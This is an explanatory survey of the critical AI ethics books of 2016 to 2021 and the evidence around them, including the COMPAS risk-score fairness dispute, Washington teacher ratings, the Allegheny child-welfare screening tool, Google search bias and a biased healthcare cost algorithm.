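# The critical AI ethics books of 2016 to 2021: arguments, evidence and influence

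## The six books and the debate they entered

Critical AI ethics examines whom automated systems serve and whom they harm, and explains the harm by social power as well as technical error. It reached a wide readership through six books published between 2016 and 2021. The books deal mainly with the United States and with systems in everyday use, such as credit scores, search engines, welfare databases and risk ratings in the courts. All six argue against the belief that a decision becomes fair once a computer makes it.

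Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* came first, in September 2016. O'Neil earned a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard, taught, and then worked in finance and as a data scientist. Her book is about formulas that grade people. She calls a model a "weapon of math destruction" if it is opaque, operates at large scale and damages the people it scores. *Automating Inequality*, by Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, followed in January 2018. It covers automated systems in American welfare, homeless services and child protection. Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, on racism in commercial search results, appeared a month later. Noble spent fifteen years in advertising and marketing before turning to library and information science.

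Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist in African American Studies at Princeton, published *Race After Technology* in 2019. The book examines technology that reproduces racial inequality while appearing fairer than what it replaces. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out a way of collecting, analysing and displaying data that draws on feminist activism and thought. D'Ignazio works in urban studies and planning at MIT, and Klein works in English and quantitative methods at Emory University. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces AI back to the mines, power supplies and low-paid labour it depends on. Crawford studies the social and political side of AI and is now a professor at the University of Southern California.

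### Predictive models and proxies

Many of the systems in these books are predictive models, which are formulas fitted to past records that score people or cases by how likely some outcome is. To build one, analysts gather old cases whose outcome they know, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, along with facts from before the outcome, such as each borrower's income and age. A computer tries different weights for those facts and keeps the set that comes closest to reproducing the recorded outcomes. The same weights then turn a new applicant's facts into a score. The method doesn't require anyone to understand why the facts and the outcome are related, only that new cases resemble the old ones.

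Analysts often can't directly measure what they want to know, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for it. For example, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no record lists every crime, so the makers of risk scores use arrests instead.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 adults, 100 of whom commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 40 of its offenders, against 20 in the second. The arrest rate is 4 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice the risk, although people in both offend at the same rate. Leaving out race or address may not help, because other facts, such as the number of earlier arrests, differ between the neighbourhoods in the same way. If the police then use the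 scores to plan patrols, the gap in next year's records may grow.

O'Neil applied this reasoning to American courts in *Recidivism risk algorithms are inherently discriminatory* (2017), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil argued that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods makes black people more likely to be arrested for a given crime, so a score tuned only for accuracy on such data will discriminate. The extent of this effect depends on how much of the gap in arrests comes from policing and how much from offending. Police also send more patrols where reported crime is higher, and arrest records alone cannot separate the two causes.

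### A shared claim, and a split over repair

All six books argue that automated systems are not neutral and that their harms fall mostly on people with little power. In an introduction reprinted by the Milwaukee Independent, Eubanks wrote that "technologies of poverty management are not neutral" and that fear of economic insecurity and hatred of the poor shape them. Crawford called AI "a registry of power", arguing that building it at scale takes so much capital that the resulting systems serve interests that are already dominant. In a 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, Crawford objected to the picture of AI as purely technical systems that are "somehow objective and neutral".

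One reply, made by the commentator John McWhorter in *Time*, is that a machine has no intentions and so cannot be racist. A review of Benjamin's book in *Full Stop* recounts the answer that legal codes and financial practices have no brains either, yet often produce racist outcomes. Benjamin is therefore talking about effects, so a programmer's good intentions do not settle whether a system is racist.

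The two parts of the shared claim need different support. The first, that a model embodies choices, follows almost directly from how people build one, since somebody picked the outcome, the proxy and the records. Evidence is needed to show whether the harms fall mainly on the poor, and whether they exceed the harms caused by the clerks and judges who made the decisions before. The answers may differ from one system to the next.

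The authors disagree about the remedy. O'Neil wants models audited and repaired, and had started an auditing company by the time the book appeared. According to Scientific American's review of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil proposed a Hippocratic Oath for data scientists and discussed how to regulate models. "The technology already exists," O'Neil wrote. "It's only the will we're lacking."

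Benjamin and Crawford doubt that this is enough. Benjamin gives the example of electronic ankle monitors, which are promoted as an alternative to jail but, in Benjamin's view, extend custody into the home. Crawford concedes that governments and companies can clean up datasets, strengthen privacy laws and create ethics boards, but calls these "partial and incomplete responses" because they take the technology for granted. Crawford compares democratising AI to democratising weapons manufacturing in the service of peace. *Atlas of AI* instead proposes a "politics of refusal", in which people first ask why anyone should use AI for a given purpose. Crawford's examples include city bans on facial recognition.

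The split is narrower than those phrases suggest. Benjamin also endorses equity audits, according to AI and Faith's *Book Review*, and one of the opening questions in such an audit is when introducing an AI system is the right answer. Crawford considers ethics "necessary but not sufficient". They differ from O'Neil mostly over where the fault lies. Better data may fix a bad proxy, but if an agency's purpose is unjust, a more accurate model will serve that purpose better.

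### The risk-score dispute of 2016

Even people who favour repairing models have to agree on what a repaired model would look like, and a 2016 dispute over one risk score showed how hard that is. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation published on 23 May, examined COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, but not race.

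The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, in line with Northpointe's own guide, and any score of 5 or more counted as "higher risk". The results for the two largest groups were these:

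| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (higher score among those with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low score among those with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a higher score | 63% | 59% |
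| New arrest among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. The opposite mistake, a low rating for someone who was later arrested, was more common among white defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in ProPublica's two-year data files, so the overall rearrest rates in particular call for caution.

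Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of bias. The company said that the reporters had ignored the two groups' different base rates, meaning the overall share of each group that reoffends. By the company's own measure, COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reanalysed the data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016) and found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended. Such a score is calibrated across groups, meaning that the same number corresponds to the same risk in both.

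Both sides had their figures broadly right, and an example shows how. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 510 reoffend in the first group and 390 in the second. Suppose also that, in both groups, a score misses 37 per cent of reoffenders and 61 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. It then correctly flags about 321 people in the first group and 246 in the second. For 61 per cent of its flags to be correct, it must also wrongly flag about 205 people in the first group and 157 in the second. Since 490 people in the first group and 610 in the second do not reoffend, the false positive rates are 42 and 26 per cent, although the other two measures are the same for both groups.

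Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If p differs between groups and PPV does not, the groups must differ in FPR, FNR or both. The equation does not determine the particular imbalance in Broward County, since a different cut-off would shift errors from one kind to the other.

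Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express probabilities. They required that scores be calibrated within each group, that reoffenders receive the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also receive the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the facts on file predict every outcome with certainty or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a court could meet the conditions by giving everybody the same uninformative score. The conditions can be nearly met only when one of those two situations nearly holds. The theorem applies to a human judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

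None of this shows which measure should count. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought calibration was hard to give up, because without it a court would treat equally risky people differently by race. Chouldechova drew attention to the consequences of the rating. If a higher-risk label added ten days in jail, then among defendants who never reoffended, black defendants would serve about two days more on average than white defendants. The gap in false positives also persisted among people with few earlier offences who faced only misdemeanour charges.

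O'Neil, who had welcomed the ProPublica report on her blog, used yet another standard in the 2017 post, the difference between groups in the share of people who get the favourable rating. If half of white defendants and 30 per cent of black defendants count as low risk, discrimination on this measure is 0.20. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly distinguished this standard from theirs and doubted that it is feasible or desirable in many risk assessments. O'Neil's post therefore uses "discriminatory" for something different from what ProPublica complained about.

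Error rates can be equalised, but the predictions then mean different things for different groups. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, from December 2016, describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that errors fell equally on black and white defendants. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a way to keep the scores calibrated while attaching recommendations with equal error rates. By Chouldechova's equation, however, a "high risk" recommendation must still mean different things in groups with different base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested changing the decision instead, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, a kind of reform that Benjamin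 distrusts.

ProPublica, Northpointe and the mathematicians who used the Broward data all used a new arrest as a proxy for reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that rearrest may be a biased measure if police arrest black people more often for the same offence. A score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still be wrong about people's conduct. Northpointe also refused to disclose its formula, which made a full check impossible and fits O'Neil's complaint about opacity.

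Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores. Researchers kept studying the episode, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls COMPAS the most extensively studied case in algorithmic fairness.

### Another worry about AI, and the books' evidence

Shortly before, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a different worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine far more capable than people, which nobody had yet built, might pursue badly chosen goals and that its makers might be unable to stop it. The book made loss of control over AI a public subject and gave prominence to AI-risk writing, which deals with the chance that very capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. O'Neil and the ProPublica reporters, by contrast, wrote about scores that courts were already using. Writers in the two camps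 later argued over which dangers deserved attention.

The six books use different kinds of evidence. O'Neil collects cases from many fields, which can show that a harm happens but seldom how often. Eubanks did fieldwork that included 105 interviews over three years, court hearings, public records and visits to a child abuse hotline. Eubanks began with organisations close to the affected families, then also spoke to caseworkers and administrators. Noble captured the results a search engine returned at particular moments. Benjamin, like D'Ignazio and Klein, mostly interprets examples through social theory, so how persuasive these books are depends heavily on whether the reader accepts the theory. Crawford traces supply chains, partly by visiting places such as the lithium ponds of Silver Peak, Nevada. None of the six relies mainly on ProPublica's method of taking thousands of scored people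 and checking what happened to them.

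## Cases and fieldwork on systems in use: O'Neil and Eubanks

O'Neil and Eubanks wrote about systems that public agencies were already running, so other researchers have been able to check some of their claims against records of what happened to teachers, pupils and families.

### O'Neil's three tests and the Washington teachers

O'Neil judges whether a model is a weapon of math destruction by whether the people it scores can find out how it works, whether it reaches or could reach very many people, and whether it harms them. These are matters of degree, and she sets no thresholds. Her example of a healthy model is baseball statistics. Anyone can look up the figures, they measure the game itself, and analysts can correct their forecasts as new results come in.

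Many of the models O'Neil criticises are not corrected when they make mistakes. An employer who rejects an applicant over a poor credit record seldom learns whether she would have done the job well. The rejection may even cause the missed payments that her poor credit predicted. Without a wage she falls behind on her bills, her credit gets worse and the next employer turns her down too. O'Neil calls this a feedback loop. Each step is plausible, but the book mostly describes such loops without measuring their strength.

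The book's first extended case comes from Washington, DC, where the school district introduced a teacher-rating scheme called IMPACT in 2009 and dismissed the lowest-rated teachers. For teachers whose pupils sat the city's tests, half of the rating at first came from a value-added score, an estimate of the teacher's effect on pupils' results. The score was based on the average difference between pupils' actual marks and the marks a formula predicted, largely from the previous year's results.

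Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher praised by her principal and pupils' parents, lost her job in 2011 along with 205 others. Some of her pupils had arrived with good marks but could barely read. She suspected, though this was never proved, that staff at their previous school had corrected the answer sheets. If so, the formula used to rate teachers set the children's expected marks too high and lowered her rating when their marks fell.

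Wysocki could not get an explanation of her score that she could check, which illustrates O'Neil's point about opacity. The damage was that she lost her job, although a school in Virginia soon hired her. The case meets the test of scale less clearly, since Washington is one district, but federal policy was then pushing many states towards similar ratings. The scheme also lacked feedback, because the district could not see how a dismissed teacher's next class would have done under her.

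Even without cheating, one year's score is a noisy measure. In an invented example, pupils' results vary by 15 points (one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) for reasons unrelated to the teacher, such as illness or trouble at home. In a class of 25 these influences partly cancel out, and the class average varies by 15/√25 = 3 points. If true differences between teachers also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the two variances add up to 9 + 9 = 18, so half the variance in scores is noise.

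A teacher who scores 6 points below average in this example is most likely about 3 points below. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, there is about an 8 per cent chance that she is actually average or better. Averaging three years of scores would cut the noise to a quarter of the variance. Some disturbances, such as a disruptive pupil, affect a whole class and would make a single year less reliable than the example suggests. O'Neil reports that Tim Clifford, an English teacher in New York, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

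A noisy rating scheme can still be useful. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff, in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), compared Washington teachers just below the line between "minimally effective" and "effective" with those just above it. Those below faced dismissal unless they improved within a year. Teachers this close to the line fall on one side or the other largely by luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, and the teachers who stayed improved their ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

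In *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), Melinda Adnot and colleagues used pupils' test results, rather than teachers' ratings, to measure learning. When low-rated teachers left, results in their school and grade rose by about 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. Fewer than a fifth of the city's teachers had value-added scores, and classroom observation counted heavily for the rest. The findings therefore support the whole scheme, including its bonuses and dismissals, more than they support the value-added formula.

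Other states did not reproduce the gains. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023), Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared states that reformed teacher evaluation in different years. They found no average effect on pupils' achievement, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations. Many states attached weaker consequences to the ratings than Washington did, which may explain the difference.

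O'Neil's complaint about individual teachers still holds despite the Washington results. A district can gain on average from dismissing low scorers even if some of them are good teachers who have little way of showing it. But the case doesn't show that the scheme harmed pupils, and the best studies of Washington suggest that it helped them.

### Eubanks in Indiana and Los Angeles

Eubanks's argument draws on the history of the poorhouses to which nineteenth-century American counties sent paupers. Officials there watched them and made relief unpleasant enough to deter others. Eubanks uses "digital poorhouse" for the automated systems that now track, sort and discipline people who use public services. The book tests the idea at three sites.

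In 2006 Indiana signed a contract worth more than a billion dollars with a group of companies led by IBM to automate applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state argued that the old system was slow and open to fraud. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers who knew their clients. A missing document or missed phone call could get an application refused for "failure to cooperate".

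Eubanks interviewed former caseworkers and families, among them the parents of Sophie Stipes, a six-year-old with severe disabilities who received such a letter about her Medicaid. By Eubanks's account, the state refused a million applications in three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. A recession that began in that period also brought more applicants, so the count alone overstates the effect of automation. The individual refusals for paperwork errors are better evidence, and in 2009 the governor himself cancelled the contract as a failure. The harm came from rigid rules and from no longer having anyone responsible for a whole case. Indiana did not use a predictive model.

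In Los Angeles, homeless people answered a long survey about their health, drug use and encounters with violence, and received a vulnerability score. The county's coordinated entry system used the scores to match people to scarce housing. Eubanks spoke to Monique Talley, who got a home and was grateful for it, and to Gary Boatwright, who had taken the survey several times and was still living in a tent.

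Eubanks objects that people without homes had to hand over intimate information, which police could obtain without a warrant, for a small chance of housing. Better scoring wouldn't have met that objection, because the shortage of housing would have remained. There is still a good case for ranking people by need, since the alternative may be to house whoever turns up first or knows a caseworker. Her interviews show how the process burdened particular people, but not whether it housed people in a worse order than before.

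### The dispute over the Allegheny tool

Eubanks's third site became the most closely studied. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation of the more serious allegations of abuse, so the tool's score affects only decisions about the other reports.

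The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes the original version of the tool, which used more than 100 facts about each child and household. These came from 21 linked sources, including records of jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. The tool estimated how likely the county was to place the child in foster care within two years if staff investigated, and how likely another report was if they did not. Staff saw the household's highest score on a scale of 1 to 20. The highest placement scores led to an investigation unless a supervisor overrode the tool.

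*A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (Eubanks, 2018), an extract from the book in Wired, describes how Eubanks shared a desk in November 2016 with Pat Gordon, who screened calls to the county's hotline. They studied the records of two poor white families. Eubanks also interviewed officials and parents. One father, Patrick Grzyb, had a record for medical neglect because he could not afford his daughter's medicine. According to Youth Today, Eubanks counted a quarter of the tool's variables as direct measures of poverty and another quarter as measures of contact with the child welfare and juvenile justice systems.

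The county published a response on 31 January 2018, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as a correction of "numerous inaccuracies". The county denied that the tool targeted poor families or that a high score automatically triggered an investigation.

In a reply of 16 February 2018, Eubanks praised the officials' openness and good intentions but held to both claims. The county's data covered families who used public services but missed those who paid for help privately, so poor families would get higher scores and more scrutiny. Eubanks quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton had added that the data could still help to protect children. The county had published the list of variables but not their weights, so outsiders could not tell which facts raised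 a score.

Suppose that neighbours report two parents from different families for neglect, and that both are being treated for addiction, one through Medicaid and the other through private insurance. Only the first parent's treatment appears in the county's records. If treatment raises the risk score, the first family looks riskier although the two are in the same position. Eubanks inferred from the county's statement that receiving public services raised the score for 55 per cent of families, which implies that it did not raise the score for the other 45 per cent.

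The argument over automatic investigations was partly about the meaning of "automatic". Eubanks called an investigation automatic if it went ahead unless a supervisor stopped it. In practice staff often did stop it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) puts agreement with the default at 61 per cent between December 2016 and November 2018. Eubanks also took the county's statement that staff threw out 30 per cent of the highest-risk cases as a sign of an unacceptable error rate. But the tool predicted what would happen to a child over two years, so its prediction could still be right even if the call about the child was baseless.

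Another question was whether the tool predicted harm to children or only the agency's behaviour. Foster placement is a proxy for maltreatment, and biased decisions could affect it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that judges decide on placements and that parents have lawyers. Its researchers also checked the scores against hospital records. Among children with the highest placement score, 0.65 per cent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest. The score is therefore related to harm outside the agency's decisions, though even a very high score is a poor guide to whether a given child will suffer that injury.

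After correcting a technical error, the county also had to lower its accuracy figure for the original model to 70 per cent. This is the chance that a child who later went into foster care had a higher score than one who did not, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Before and after the tool

Dalton told StateScoop that such tools help workers make less biased decisions than "gut alone". *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), produced under a contract with the county, tested that claim. It compared decisions on about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with decisions on about 34,000 reported afterwards.

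More of the investigated children needed further action or were the subject of a new report within two months. This improvement faded faster for Black children. The racial gap in cases opened for services narrowed, mainly because the county opened more cases for white children. Investigation rates had been falling before the county introduced the tool, but the decline then largely stopped, most noticeably for Black children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince detected no gain in consistency among the 11 screeners they could follow.

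NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals of children, objected that the county had reduced the disparity "in the worst possible way", by drawing in more white families. Whether that was bad depends on whether those families needed help. The investigators who opened the cases judged that something was wrong without having seen the scores. The study can't isolate the tool's effect, though, because the county changed other screening rules at the same time.

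Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) examined a later version of the tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' September 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the racial gap shrank by 32 per cent for investigations, 92 per cent for opened cases and 100 per cent for removals from home. Only the change in opened cases was statistically significant. The later period also overlapped with the pandemic.

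*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a longer period, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 percentage points. The overall gap later widened, but the reduction lasted for reports with the highest scores, where investigation was the default.

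Rittenhouse and colleagues used the reports that staff had to investigate by law as a comparison group, and estimated that the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points. The estimate is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Two of the three researchers had helped to build the tool.

None of these studies shows what effect the score would have by itself. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) simulates that case by assuming that the county investigated every child with a high score. It uses corrected data from the county to repeat a study that Hao-Fei Cheng had led earlier that year.

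| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

These results offer support to both sides. Decisions based on the score alone would have been far more unequal than those of the workers who used it, which fits Eubanks's suspicion of the data. But the workers' own gap did not grow once they had the score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the simulation of the score alone purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to act without people. The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. The score was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that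 they could not say which was more accurate.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined the tool's design in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* (2023). The tool used public behavioural health records, which include people who seek care for a disability, so a household with a disabled member could receive a higher risk score. Showing staff only the highest score in each household would have labelled about 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of others. The estimates used records from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. The ACLU also found that other designs might have reduced the disparities with no meaningful loss of accuracy. After civil rights complaints in 2022, the US Justice Department began scrutinising the tool for possible disability discrimination, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023).

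### Randomised trials of similar tools

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the main weakness of the before-and-after studies by running a randomised trial. It took place in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, used a tool from the same developers, and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The teams deciding which reports to investigate could see the score for a random half of households. The researchers then followed the children through hospital records.

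In the February 2026 version of the paper, hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The p-value was 0.068, meaning that if the tool did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was narrowly significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.046). In an earlier version, the fall in injuries was 29 per cent.

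The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor did they simply pick those with high scores. The tool summarised a family's history but included nothing about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills think, based on the teams' notes, that the tool freed workers from searching old records and let them concentrate on what had changed. That would explain how a score can help even when workers do not follow it.

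The evidence on race is thinner, because only 170 of the children were Black. With the tool, workers investigated low-scoring Black children much less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Differences in harm between groups also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. The county's 2023 summary of the Allegheny research listed the narrowing in this trial as significant, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers, although the researchers registered their plan in advance and used hospital data the developers did not have.

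Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received the score when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Providing it increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

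More foster care is a benefit if those children were in danger and a serious harm if they were not. The fall in later reports suggests better protection, but children in foster care are also less likely to be reported at home. O'Neil's feedback loop could also arise here if a county later fits a new model to its placement records, because those records will include placements that the old scores helped to cause.

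The trials make it hard to argue that risk scores in child protection generally hurt the children they are meant to protect. They are weaker evidence about Eubanks's case, because they took place elsewhere, with other models and rules. She observed the first version of one tool, which Allegheny County replaced in November 2018. The 2019 evaluation, which had mixed results, is the closest test of what she saw.

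Eubanks also objects to scoring only the poor. A trial comparing reported families with and without a score doesn't address this objection, because in both groups the families who rely on public services have long records and those who buy help privately have short ones. A direct test would need private health and treatment records to check whether families whose children later suffered equal harm had received equal scores. Even if they had, that wouldn't settle whether a county should be allowed to search people's records because they once asked it for help.

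## Search results, social theory and supply chains: Noble, Benjamin, D'Ignazio and Klein, Crawford

The other four books make broader claims than O'Neil's and Eubanks's, about how technology portrays groups of people, whose interests it serves and what resources it uses up. These claims are harder to test, although later studies provide evidence on several of them.

### Noble and the search for "black girls"

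In 2009 a friend suggested that Noble type "black girls" into Google. She repeated the search in 2011, hoping to find something to entertain her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page full of pornography, although her query contained no sexual terms. Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) reproduces the first page of results from 18 September 2011. Jack Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 studies of algorithms, notes that in Noble's original study five of the top ten results were sexualised and three were blogs about Black women's social or cultural life.

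Google's early ranking method treated a link from one page to another as a vote, so popular pages tended to rank higher. Noble argues that popularity only partly explains the rankings, because Google is an advertising company. Advertisers choose keywords and pay when someone clicks, and she believes this trade also shapes the unpaid results. As graduate students, Google's founders warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", a warning Noble cites. The stereotypes are much older than the web. Noble uses the term "technological redlining" for digital sorting that repeats older racial exclusion, as in housing and banking.

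The dated captures prove that the results appeared, but not what caused them. Advertising money may have pushed pornography up the page, or users may have clicked on it more than on anything else. Pornographers may also have been better than other site owners at getting their pages ranked. Noble describes how outsiders could manipulate Google without paying it, by repeatedly linking a phrase to a page, which is how a search for "miserable failure" led to a page about George W. Bush.

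LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, gave The Markup (2020) another explanation, that porn companies had probably done more than anyone else to produce material that Google could match to the phrase. Noble replied that there were many Black communities online and that search engines had failed to reflect them. Researchers would need Google's own data on links and clicks, or experiments with its ranking, to decide between these accounts.

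Google's responsibility doesn't depend entirely on the answer. Noble points out that the company filtered neo-Nazi sites in France and Germany to comply with the law, so it could change results when it had to. According to the extract from her book in *Time*, Google also changed the results for "black girls" about five months after she wrote about them in *Bitch* magazine in 2012. Noble doesn't claim that her article was the reason.

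Google took longer to change its advertising tools. In July 2020 The Markup's reporters entered "Black girls" into the tool that suggests keywords to Google's advertisers and got 435 suggestions, 203 of which Google's own filter classed as adult. "White girls" produced no suggestions. Google removed the terms after the reporters asked about them. The company later told Paresh Dave of Reuters that it had cut explicit results by 30 per cent in a year for searches such as "latina teenager".

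Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, tested the problem on a larger scale. In July and August 2020 they ran 1,694 searches through servers in the United States and Ireland, combining 242 national, ethnic and religious terms with words such as "women" and "boys". Sexualised results for Black women no longer appeared on the first page. But more than 80 per cent of the searches that regularly drew advertisements were about women or girls, and over 90 per cent of the advertisements led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites. The searches with the most advertisements were mainly about women from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

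They also looked for the link between advertising and unpaid results that Noble suspected. In the American sample, sites that advertised supplied 2.9 per cent of the unpaid links on searches with advertisements and 2.3 per cent on searches without them. This difference was statistically significant, but the Irish one was negligible (0.06 against 0.05 per cent). Even the American difference is weak evidence that advertising affects ranking, because a site that sells introductions to Ukrainian women will both advertise on that subject and have pages about it.

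A more recent audit found that Google's results reflected reality much more closely. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, collected image results for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries in August 2023. Women made up about 29 per cent of the people shown for lower chambers, slightly more than their share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The audit did not cover race. In separate experiments, people who saw results that left out most of the women or nonwhite politicians then underestimated those groups' share of seats by roughly 10 percentage points. This supports Noble's premise that skewed results can mislead people, although the actual results in the audit were not skewed in that way.

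### Benjamin and the New Jim Code

Benjamin focuses more on a pattern, which she calls the New Jim Code, than on a single company. The term covers new technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people regard as fairer than the systems they replaced. It adapts the title of Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, which argues that officially colour-blind laws fill American prisons with Black people much as openly racist laws once enforced segregation.

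Each of the book's first four chapters covers one form of the New Jim Code. Engineered inequity is bias that enters through a system's design or data. Benjamin's example is a 2016 beauty contest judged by software, in which nearly all of the 44 winners were white and only one had dark skin. Default discrimination happens when designers overlook a racial history and then treat the result as a glitch. *Discriminatory data*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, describes a Black woman whose Google Maps directions gave Malcolm X Boulevard as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". She joked that this was how she knew no Black engineers worked at Google.

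Coded exposure makes people either too hard or too easy to see. Kodak calibrated its colour film on white sitters, so dark skin came out badly, while surveillance cameras watch dark-skinned people disproportionately. Technological benevolence covers products promoted as help that also extend control, such as the ankle monitors Benjamin criticises.

The film and the contest are stronger examples than the software that reads X as ten, because their errors varied with skin colour. The software will be right about many names, and one mistake can't show whether a more diverse team would have caught it. Benjamin writes that she was more interested in connections than in comparisons, a remark Longworth quotes in a largely admiring review for *Science & Technology Studies*. Without comparisons, though, readers can't tell how many technologies fit the pattern. Longworth also found few concrete suggestions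 for the "abolitionist tools" of the subtitle.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in the same year as the book, provides a much firmer test. It examined a score that a large American hospital used to choose patients for extra care, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs in the coming year as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, and the hospital automatically put forward everyone whose score was above the 97th percentile.

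At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, since patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. It would have met the standard Northpointe used to defend its court scores. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The scores therefore made patients with unmet needs look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

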